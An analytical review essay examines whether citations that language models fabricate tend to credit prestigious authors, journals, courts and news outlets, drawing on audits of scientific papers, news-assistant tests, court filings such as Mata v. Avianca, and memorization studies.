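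The reference mentioned earlier, which gives a real paper prominent but entirely wrong authors, lists David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. Its DOI is correct, so a reader who followed the link would find the right paper under other people's names. A second reference credits a real paper on Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil and Andrew Petersen. None of them wrote it, and "Stuart MacNeil" looks like a garbled version of a well-known scholar's name, which makes it hard to decide whether to count the reference as crediting a prominent researcher.

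Wrong authors may be less common than 17 out of 30 suggests. The auditors looked specifically for real titles whose authors didn't match the record, but they checked references that matched no record only if they seemed to cite a computing-education venue. Crediting a real paper to the wrong people still matters, because it also takes credit away from those who did the work. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count substantially wrong author lists as hallucinations, along with works that do not exist. A tally of prominent names under that definition could differ from one limited to invented titles.

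### Recognised experts in medicine

The strongest description of prestigious authors comes from biomedicine. Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, also led the *Lancet* audit. According to The Decoder, his team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central and flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Like Zhao and colleagues, the team defined a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*.

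In the Chinese-language interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, 林 (2026) asked Topaz how fabricated references differ from older citation errors. He replied that people used to get page numbers wrong or misreport a study's findings, but the study existed. The new references cite studies that don't exist, but they fit the paper's subject, have believable dates and name real, well-known researchers in the field. He gave the example of a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal about a narrow area of surgery. Of its 30 checked references, 18 were fabricated, and all 18 named genuine experts in that area.

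Topaz was answering a question about the most extreme case his team had found, so the surgical paper is weak evidence about the average case. Reports of the audit do not state how many of the 4,046 references name real experts, or how those experts compare with the researchers credited in real references. Practical Neurology notes that the audit also excluded references without PubMed identifiers. If the least convincing inventions tend to lack identifiers, the audit would have missed many of them.

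Medicine may differ from computer science. A narrow surgical specialty has few active authors, and their names recur throughout its literature, so a model writing about it has a small stock of names, most of which belong to experts. Machine learning has many thousands of authors, many of whom share names. The same process could therefore produce recognised surgeons in one field and, in the other, common names such as Chang Liu that don't suggest a particular researcher. Zhao and colleagues' author analysis covers only arXiv, so it cannot test this.

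Fabricated references that credit real experts are also the most likely to be noticed. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah S. Richardson, a professor, about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Editors can write only to people who exist, and nobody complains on behalf of placeholder names like John Smith and Jane Doe. Readers are also more likely to question an unfamiliar paper if they know the author's work. Collections of anecdotes will therefore contain a higher proportion of famous names than fabricated references as a whole.

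The typical fabricated reference thus credits plausible names rather than famous authors, at least in computer science, where most of the hand-checked examples come from. Some of these names belong to nobody, some to researchers who happen to share them, and a minority to people whom specialists would recognise. The names that lead to a real profile show a measurable lean toward prolific authors, though its size is uncertain. In small medical specialties, recognised experts may be the rule, but that claim rests on Topaz's description, and nobody has yet counted the names.

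## Whether real references suggested by models lean the same way

When a model suggests papers that do exist, they tend to be among the most cited in their field. This preference for works or authors that are already highly cited is called popularity bias. Researchers can measure how famous a real paper is by counting its citations. An invented paper has none, so they can compare only the names on it with those on real references.

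Petiška (2023) described this bias early, but on weak evidence, in *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals*. Petiška had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write introductions to review articles on ten branches of environmental science, with 25 references in each. The median reference supposedly had 1,184.5 citations, and *Nature* was the most common journal, followed by *Science*. However, Petiška doesn't report checking whether the references existed. The citation counts and the journal tally came from ChatGPT itself, and some of the counts are impossible. In environmental engineering, the median of 5,590 citations is higher than the count for the most cited work, 1,024. The claim in the full title that ChatGPT relies "solely" on Google Scholar's counts is based on ChatGPT's own account of how it chose the references.

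### GPT-4o's suggestions for 10,000 papers

Later studies checked the references against databases and did find a popularity bias. Algaba, Mazijn and Holst (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, had models suggest references for the in-text citations of papers. The suggestions followed human citation patterns but favored highly cited papers more strongly.

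*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in journals from the top quarter of their fields. The researchers gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper itself cited, which GPT-4o supplied from memory. The researchers then compared these suggestions with each paper's own reference list, so the two sets match in subject and period.

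Of the 274,497 references GPT-4o supplied, 116,939 (43%) matched a record in SciSciNet, a large database of scientific papers. The true share of real references was probably a little higher. When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, all 42 matched references were real, but so were five of the 58 unmatched ones.

About 90% of GPT-4o's existing references were among the top 10% most cited papers for their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the references that the papers' authors had chosen. The prestigious journals *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten most common journals for GPT-4o's existing references but not for the human ones. *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*, which publish many papers but are less prestigious, made the top ten only for the human references.

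GPT-4o also suggested 28.7% of the existing references for more than one of the 10,000 papers, whereas only 8.8% appeared in the reference list of the paper it suggested them for.

Some of the gap may arise because researchers cite their own work and their colleagues', most of which is less famous than the classics of a field. Algaba and colleagues found fewer self-citations among GPT-4o's suggestions. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which hid citations in papers and compared the models' replacements with the originals, found that models favour socially close researchers less than people do. Leaving out such references would raise the typical citation count even without a preference for famous work. The same study found that the models' bias varies with the purpose of the citation, so it isn't just a uniform preference for popular papers.

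The task may also have encouraged well-known answers. GPT-4o was given only an abstract, whereas the authors also cited sources for particular methods and measurements in the full text. A person who had read only the abstract might well have listed the standard works too.

### Famous papers on request, and in real use

In Naser's test of ten models, the confirmed references were also highly cited. The median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5-nano, while Naser puts the medians for the four fields between 50 and 100. But Naser gives no source for the field medians, and the comparison is unfair because the prompts asked for important papers or significant advances, so any good answer would consist largely of highly cited papers. A better baseline would be the papers experts name when given the same request.

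Papers that are free to read made up between 77% and 92% of each model's confirmed references, although the prompts did not ask for them. Naser puts their usual share of the literature at 50% to 55%. The difference suggests that the models favoured papers whose full text was available for training. However, one of the four fields was AI, where papers are free to read more often than most.

Zhao and colleagues studied real use and found that the valid references in papers with fabrications lean toward highly cited authors and prolific ones. They call this result suggestive, because nobody knows which of the valid references came from a model. The less experienced teams behind these papers might also have cited the best-known authors without a model's help. Checking what the same researchers cited before ChatGPT existed would be one way to separate the two explanations.

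### Why famous works drop out of the fabricated pool

Even a model with no preference for famous papers could produce real references mostly to famous papers, because it recalls them more reliably. Suppose it attempts 100 references, half to famous papers and half to obscure ones, and gets 80% of the famous ones right but only 20% of the obscure ones. It will produce 50 real references, 40 of them to famous papers. Of its 50 failures, 40 will be attempts at obscure papers.

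The popularity of the real references therefore doesn't show that the fabricated ones are prestigious. If anything, this selection effect means that fabricated references should come mostly from the less famous parts of a literature, but it doesn't determine which names the model attaches to them. A model that fails to reproduce an obscure paper's details could still give *Nature* as the journal if it fills the gap with a name that is common in its training text. Both the popularity of real references and any prestige skew in fabricated ones could result from how often works and names appear in that text.

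Selection could nearly account for the headline figures from GPT-4o. At most about 30% of human references were in the top 1%, and 43% of GPT-4o's references existed. If GPT-4o had attempted 100 references with the same mix of papers that people cite, and had recalled all 30 in the top 1% plus 13 others, about 70% of its real references would have been in the top 1%, compared with the observed share of a little over 60%.

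Algaba and colleagues compared the GPT-4o suggestions that existed for each paper with an equal number of the most cited references in the paper's own list. Those top references are the most famous set that better recall of famous works could produce from that list. GPT-4o's references were still more highly cited overall, so it must have tried to cite more famous works than people do, as well as recalling them better.

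The difference was not statistically significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine. The sample contains few papers in history and philosophy, but medicine is one of its largest fields, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the result there. In medicine, selection may account for most of the popularity bias.

Naser's results also suggest that selection is only part of the explanation. If it were the full explanation, the models with the worst recall would get only the most famous papers right, so their real references would have the highest citation counts. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, which had two of the higher hallucination rates, had the lowest median counts. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest hallucination rates and medians above 1,000. However, they also gave about half as many references as the other models, perhaps because they stopped after the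 best-known papers.

### What the non-existent suggestions looked like

Algaba and colleagues also analysed the 157,558 suggestions that matched no record. These were more recent than the suggestions that did match, and their titles were slightly closer in meaning to the paper GPT-4o was shown. That makes sense, because a model can build an invented title directly from the abstract but has to take a real title as its authors wrote it.

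To compare journals, the researchers searched the unmatched references for official journal names and standard abbreviations. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were in the top ten for the existing references but not for the unmatched ones. This fits the selection argument, because papers in those journals are often famous enough for GPT-4o to recall correctly, so they don't end up in the unmatched group.

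*PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters* were missing from this top ten as well. Both should have been there if the unmatched references named journals in the same proportions as human references do. This is the closest published result to a count of the journals named in fabricated references, and it hints at a skew away from large, less selective journals. But a top-ten ranking doesn't show what share of the references name prestigious journals. The method also leaves out invented journal names, and the hand check implies that about 9% of the unmatched references were real papers.

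### Choosing from papers the model can see

Researchers can give a model a list of real papers to choose from, so that it doesn't have to recall titles. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), by Jiangen He, used this approach and found a gender bias in the models' choices. The paper also cites earlier studies in which gender, ethnic and national biases were weaker in reference lists written by models than in those written by people.

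Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, also removed the usual signs of prestige. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the real titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented surnames, assigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts. In each of 120 prompts, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten.

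The 12 most popular papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on which of the 11 models was tested, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Each model also left between two and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. The models came from three companies, but their preferences were similar, with an average correlation of 0.65. In trial runs without the limit of ten papers, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

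Eight researchers who knew the field completed 53 of the same prompts, and their choices were close to random. The 12 papers they chose most often received 18.9% of the citations, compared with the 18.7% expected from random choice on those 53 prompts. One person completed 41 of the 53, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general, but it can also hardly be due to many people's different tastes cancelling out.

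The models still preferred papers that look central to the field, favouring work on core methods and theory over applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the favourites, for example, while a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among the least favoured. This preference could contribute to popularity bias even if the models remembered no titles, because papers on core methods tend to attract citations from all over a field.

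The models may still have recognised some papers from their abstracts. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues had models rewrite all the titles and abstracts, then gave the new versions to GPT-5 mini. Its preferences barely changed. For the four rewrites that best kept the meaning while changing the wording, the correlation with its original preferences was at least 0.96. So it wasn't relying on familiar phrases, but it could still have recognised a paper from its ideas.

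Another experiment may help explain the shared preference. The researchers added papers that the models had written, which could not have been in any model's training text. Each model still had favourites among these, but the correlation between models was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers. The models may have agreed about real papers partly because they had absorbed the papers' reputations. But the new papers may also have differed less in how central they were to the field, which would leave the models less to agree about.

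Comparing the models' preferences with the papers' actual citation counts would help decide between these explanations. But it would not show how strongly models favour truly famous papers, because every paper in the set had between 50 and 500 citations.

The invented surnames and random years together accounted for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and most of that came from the surnames. These names had no reputation, and the researchers found no pattern in their length or first letter that explained the effect. Putting eminent researchers' names on some of the papers would show how much more a famous name adds.

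## Invented news stories, court cases and official documents

Invented news stories and court cases are evidence about prestige only if the model chose the name. When a user asks for a *Guardian* article and the model makes one up, the invention borrows the newspaper's reputation, but the user chose the newspaper. Most large tests of news citations also specify the outlet. Cases where the model chose the name tend to be single incidents, and people often noticed them because the name was famous.

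### News tests that supplied the outlet

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok 3. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original within the first three results. The tools still got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

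More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. Some of these links are wrong details rather than fabricated references, because Grok 3 often identified an article correctly but made up its address.

Each excerpt in the test had one correct outlet, but a wrong answer could name any other. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 answers. The Tow Center didn't publish a count of the sources it named instead, which could show whether its errors favoured well-known outlets. Search would make such a count harder to interpret, because the tools sometimes cited copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL. A tool that finds the Yahoo copy of a local paper's story will name a much bigger brand than the original, even if it doesn't otherwise tend to name big brands.

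The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers overall. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These problems included missing sources and claims that the cited source didn't support, as well as invented links.

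Every question began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", DW being Germany's international broadcaster. Gemini's answers often named the requested broadcaster without using its material. One answer to a question from NPR, the US public radio network, claimed to use NPR sources but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. Gemini was borrowing the names of respected broadcasters, but the testers had supplied those names, and the EBU suggests that the instruction itself may have prompted these sourcing claims.

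Three of the assistants also produced links to pages that don't exist. Some of these links were to the participating broadcasters' own sites, which is also unsurprising given the instruction. But EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an invented link to Wikipedia. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked ChatGPT whether Türkiye is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to an article called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". There is no such article, and no official EU policy of that name.

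ChatGPT used Wikipedia there without being asked to, but it also cited Wikipedia more than any other source. CBC's French-language counterpart, Radio-Canada, counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58% were Wikipedia pages. The EBU notes that Canadian news organisations are suing OpenAI, which may have pushed the share up. At that rate, an invented link would be more likely to point to Wikipedia than to all other sites combined, even if reputation played no part.

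Both studies tested models from the first half of 2025, and answers to news questions have become more accurate since. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, and the best three answered between 93.7% and 95.6% correctly. The test covered only BBC stories, and it doesn't show whether invented links have become rarer, because a chatbot can pick the right option without citing anything.

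### News requests that left the choice open

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Québec, ran a smaller test that is more useful for this question. Every morning in September 2025, he asked seven AI tools in French for the five most important news events in Québec, with the exact address of at least one source for each, without naming an outlet. In J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, he writes that a bus shortage disrupted school transport on 12 September because operators had withdrawn electric buses with a technical fault. Gemini instead reported a drivers' strike and cited a news site whose French name means "fictitious example".

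A reference gains no prestige from an outlet whose name shows that it doesn't exist. The name resembles the placeholder authors, such as "Firstname Lastname", in the invented NeurIPS citations, and may have a similar origin. Programming guides contain many made-up web addresses that exist only to illustrate a format.

It is also one name in 839 responses. Roy found that 18% of the responses relied on sources other than news media, including government websites, lobby groups and imaginary sources. Most of the others named news outlets, but only 37% of all responses gave a complete, genuine web address. Most of the rest led to an error page, the outlet's home page or one of its sections.

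Roy has published his spreadsheet, so somebody could check whether dead links name major newspapers more often than working links do. Such a difference could come from a prestige skew, but it could also come from publishers blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Most news media block AI companies' crawlers. If the major papers block them more thoroughly, a tool may find a story on another site, correctly credit the paper that broke it, and have to guess the address.

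### Why famous outlets dominate the known cases

The best-known invented news articles were attributed to the *Guardian*. In 2023, Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, explained that ChatGPT, when asked about articles on a certain subject, "had simply made some up". According to InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"*, one invented piece seemed believable even to the journalist credited with it. Futurism reported that the chatbot had also made up bylines.

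Moran's wording suggests that the user asked about a subject and ChatGPT chose the newspaper, but the user could have asked for *Guardian* articles. Even if ChatGPT did choose it, one case is weak evidence of how often models choose such papers. The *Guardian* hears from readers who can't find an article, has staff who can search for it, and can publish what they learn. Other outlets then repeat the story because their readers know the paper. An article credited to a trade magazine that closed years ago would probably go unnoticed.

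This kind of selection can make a minority look like a majority. Suppose models invent 1,000 stories and credit 200 to famous outlets and 800 to obscure ones. If one in ten of the stories credited to famous outlets is publicly exposed, and one in a hundred of the others, the public will hear of 28 cases. Twenty of them, or 71%, will involve a famous outlet, although only 20% of all the invented stories were credited to one.

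### Where *Mata v. Avianca*'s invented cases came from

Court cases are less exposed to this problem, because lawyers have a reason to look up whatever their opponents cite, however obscure the court. The first notorious example came out this way. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Avianca's lawyers then couldn't find most of the cases he cited.

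An American case citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and page in a series of law reports, the court and the year. The series usually narrows down the court. *U.S. Reports*, for example, contains only Supreme Court decisions, and the *Federal Reporter* contains those of the federal appeals courts. So a model can hardly invent a case without assigning it to a court, and it has few to choose from. There are 13 federal appeals courts and 94 federal trial courts, compared with many thousands of journals. It is therefore less remarkable for an invented case to name a real court than for an invented article to name a real journal, and the choice of court is more telling than the fact that the court exists.

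Castel's order fining the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) listed six opinions that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT had attributed one each to the Eleventh Circuit, the Second Circuit and the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. It had attributed the other three to state appeals courts in Illinois, Texas and Georgia, even though one of Schwartz's prompts had asked for holdings in federal cases. It attributed none to the Supreme Court, whose ruling would have settled the matter.

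The opinions also named real judges, mostly from the right courts. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the supposed Eleventh Circuit decision, listed Adalberto Jordan as its author and Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham as the other panel members. Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on that court, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit. *Miller v. United Airlines* listed the most widely recognisable name, that of former US attorney general Alberto R. Gonzales, among the airline's lawyers. The docket numbers and page references led to real but unrelated cases, just as the DOIs of invented articles often lead to unrelated papers.

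*Varghese* cites other cases, and Castel looked up a dozen of them. Six did not exist as cited. The other six were real, with correct names and page references, but didn't contain the words quoted or support the point. Three of the real cases came from the Supreme Court. None of the non-existent ones were attributed to it, but *Varghese* attributed four of them to the Eleventh Circuit, which makes sense because appeals courts regularly cite their own precedents.

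A dozen citations are too few to establish a rate, but we would expect this pattern if ChatGPT recalls Supreme Court cases better than other cases, just as models recall famous papers better than obscure ones.

Two of the non-existent citations are also altered versions of real cases. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of *U.S. Reports*, but *Varghese* cites it as an Eleventh Circuit decision in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is a Second Circuit decision in volume 330 of the *Federal Reporter*, but it was cited as a ruling by a bankruptcy court in New Hampshire, in volume 330 of the *Bankruptcy Reporter*. Both citations kept the name and volume number but replaced the court with a less prestigious one. If the model filled gaps in its recall with more prestigious sources, the ranking of the courts would have changed in the other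 direction.

### Which courts and justices models know best

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 answered questions about real court cases. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked up to 14 kinds of question about them, such as which court decided the case and who wrote the majority opinion. On the questions they could check against records, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time.

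All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on trial-court cases. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because a citation to *U.S. Reports* identifies the court that decided the case, whereas a citation to the trial-court series leaves 94 possibilities. But prominence also mattered among Supreme Court cases, which all share that advantage. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by how central they are in the network of citations between decisions. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile.

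Accuracy on the appeals courts didn't consistently rise with prestige. The models were most accurate on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and did fairly well on the First, Second and Third, but they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential. The Ninth Circuit handles more cases than any other, so the amount written about a court may matter more than its prestige.

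One of the questions comes close to testing whether models favour prestigious names. Dahl and colleagues asked models who wrote the majority opinion in a Supreme Court case, then compared how often they named each justice with how many of the sampled opinions that justice had written. Most of the evidence about news and law lacks a matched baseline like this. The models credited a small number of justices far too often, and some, but not all, leaned towards the most recognisable ones. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, an influential justice who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, while PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is remembered more for his dissents, including the one in *Dred Scott*.

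The models name certain justices too often, and some of those justices are famous, but a preference for famous names is not needed to explain this. Dahl and colleagues set the models to give their single most likely answer when asked who wrote an opinion. Suppose one justice wrote 30% of the opinions in some decade, more than any colleague. A model that can identify a case's decade but has no other information about it will be right most often if it names that justice every time, and so it will credit him with all of the opinions when he wrote only 30% of them. Story and McLean each served for more than 30 years between 1812 and 1861, and the oldest cases were among those on which the models made the most mistakes. The comparison also concerns real cases attributed to the wrong author, so it shows which names a model falls back on but not which it would attach to a case it had invented.

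### What collected filings can show

For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the results. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated. The figure fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but had risen to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. They required only that the case exist and that its name match the volume and page, so citations that misstated what a real case had decided still passed.

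GPT-4o also cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Other decisions had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues present this as a problem for people checking the citations, because obscure cases take longer to find. It also fits the selection effect, since a model with a better memory can get more of the obscure cases right. But GPT-4o may also have made more specialised arguments, and the figures don't separate what a model tried to cite from what it could recall.

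These results also don't show whether 500 or even 105 citations is unusually high for a case that lawyers rely on. The same researchers collected 245 appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them, to test software that detects false citations. The cases cited in those briefs would make a reasonable baseline, though a rough one, because the 92 requests imitated filings that courts had already flagged.

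They also gathered more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, and other collections have grown quickly. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In Canada, Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 decisions published since January 2024 that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. Zheng, a former litigator who is building a citation checker, counted 42 courts that had received the false citations. Judging whether the invented cases borrow prestige would require a count of the courts they were attributed to, which neither he nor Liu and colleagues give in their main results.

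Some invented cases borrow only modest authority. One filing cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a decision of a Pennsylvania appeals court, with a reference number that belongs to a different case from a federal court in New York. Other filings borrow the Supreme Court's authority by misquoting a real decision. A plaintiff suing a video-game company, for example, attributed words to *Chambers v. NASCO* that don't appear in it. There are thousands of real Supreme Court decisions to misquote, and anyone who looks up the citation will find that the case exists. A tally limited to invented cases would therefore miss much of this borrowing.

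A tally would also have to exclude ordinary slips. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of their study, Liu and colleagues describe a brief from before the chatbot era that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* instead of volume 276. The case is real, but its name doesn't match the cited page. As with mistitled papers, counting such slips as inventions could create a false skew toward prestigious sources.

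Collections of filings avoid the publicity problem, but they are also selective. Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of such cases, notes that it covers decisions in cases where AI produced the false material, not the larger number of false citations in court papers. A false citation is included only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. In 54 of Zheng's 111 decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so nobody could sort those fictitious cases by their supposed court without going back to the filings.

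It is hard to say whether the collections overrepresent or underrepresent invented Supreme Court decisions. An invented decision is easy to expose because the Court decides few cases and lawyers know many of them, so those that reach a judge are likely to enter the collections. But a lawyer who drafts with a chatbot is also more likely to spot such a decision before filing, which would keep it out. People without lawyers made the submissions in 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions, and they would catch fewer invented cases before filing.

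### Books, archives and official reports

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list that credited Brit Bennett with *Hurricane Season*, Min Jin Lee with *Nightshade Market* and Rumaan Alam with *The Longest Day*. All three are established novelists, but none wrote the book credited to them. The Mill, a Manchester news outlet, reports that the freelance journalist behind the list had relied on a chatbot. Besides the novelists' names, the list borrowed two existing titles, by accident or not. Fernanda Melchor wrote a novel called *Hurricane Season*, and Cornelius Ryan's *The Longest Day* is a well-known history of D-Day.

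Newspapers' summer reading lists nearly always feature established writers, so the famous names are not evidence of a skew toward prestige. A fair test would compare them with the names on genuine lists from the same newspapers. The famous names also helped expose the mistake, because readers who like Min Jin Lee know what she has published.

When a chatbot invents an archival record, the subject of the request often determines which archive it names. In 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers that chatbots can produce references to archival records that do not exist. Such a reference uses the archive's name and imitates its catalogue numbers. A model asked for Red Cross correspondence about prisoners of war almost has to cite the Red Cross archives, as a historian would. The warning is good evidence that people look for these records, but it can't show that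 models are more likely to cite eminent archives than obscure ones.

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report borrowed the authority of both scholars and courts by citing nonexistent works under the names of real academics and attributing an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, uncovered the errors. He first noticed a book he had never heard of, credited to a law professor at his own university and apparently outside her field. He might have missed it if the AI model had credited it to someone he didn't know.

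## How frequent names in training text fill gaps in a model's memory

Most famous journals have names that appear often in training text, so a model could put one on an invented paper simply by using common names when its memory fails. The model writes a reference one field at a time, basing each field on the request and the fields already written. If the training text contained the same reference many times, the first few fields make the right continuation much more likely than any other, and the model reproduces it. Otherwise, many continuations remain possible, and the model picks one that is likely for the subject. The most likely names are those that appear most often alongside that subject.

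In a narrow subject, the frequent names may be ones that few outsiders know. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. No such paper exists, but Chitturi and Raghunathan did publish together in 2007, and a 2005 paper by other people has a title that begins with "RFM and CLV".

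Both of those real papers appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. The invented one names a much less prestigious journal that specialises in customer data. If the model favoured prestigious sources, it would probably have kept the better journal, whereas filling a gap with whatever suits the subject could easily produce the lesser one. This is a single example, but it shows that the two explanations can make different predictions.

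### Which details GPT-4.1 recalled and which it guessed

Niimi first reported the main experiment in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), and the extended version analyses the same records in more detail. GPT-4.1 suggested five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without searching. Niimi looked up all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing.

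For the real papers, Niimi used software to score how similar each record was to the true one, with 1 meaning practically identical. The scores rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

which gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The score is forgiving. One record got 0.80 even though its co-authors, venue and page numbers were wrong.

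Niimi also estimated that the model starts to shift from making up details to recalling them at about 90 citations, and that it can reproduce a record almost word for word from about 1,200. The second figure is based on the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, 1,248, and a higher count doesn't guarantee accurate recall. GPT-4.1 got the venue, the year and the last author wrong for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, even though that paper had more than 12,000 citations.

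One of Niimi's comparisons is weaker than it looks because its 100 records include 17 invented papers, which score 0 by definition. On a scale from 0 to 2, records above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 and the rest averaged 0.725. Invented papers have no citations, so presumably they were all in the lower group. Without them, that group would average about 1.1, and most of the gap would disappear. The correlation of 0.75 avoids this problem because it uses only real papers.

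A larger test found a much weaker link between citations and memory. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, gave 17 open models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The correlation between the models' scores and the papers' citations was only 0.15. But half of these papers had 24 citations or fewer, well below Niimi's lower threshold, and most of the citations came after the models had finished training. Some questions may also have been too easy because, as Shen and colleagues describe it, the question about a paper's title contained the title. Niimi's sample consists of papers that GPT-4.1 suggested, and nearly half of them had more than 818 citations. The strong correlation in that sample probably holds across its wide range, from obscure papers to classics, but is weak evidence about differences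 among obscure ones.

Niimi then checked each field in the 68 partly wrong records. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and venues were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even after that. This pattern makes sense because people who discuss a paper usually mention its title and first author, while its venue appears mainly in reference lists.

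So GPT-4.1 guessed the venue for many real papers, and it chose respectable venues that suited the subject. It moved the retrieval paper from NeurIPS to *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, "Switch Transformers" from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to NeurIPS, and a review of self-supervised learning from *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* to *Neural Networks*. None of these changes added much prestige, but the real venues were already so good that there was little to gain.

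Models seem to recall venues much more easily in medicine. In the biomedical test of 26 models, nearly all the references that led to a real paper named the right journal. Linardon and colleagues found the wrong journal in 20 of 132 real references, about as often as they found a wrong title or author. Niimi's figures look worse partly because they leave out the 15 correct records. They may also look worse because a computer science paper often appears as a preprint, then at a conference and sometimes again in a journal, so the training text gives it several venues. Niimi's prompt also asked for the "journal" in a field whose leading venues are mostly conferences. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that other studies also found that titles are the most accurate field and that volume and page numbers are often wrong, so the studies disagree mainly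 about venues.

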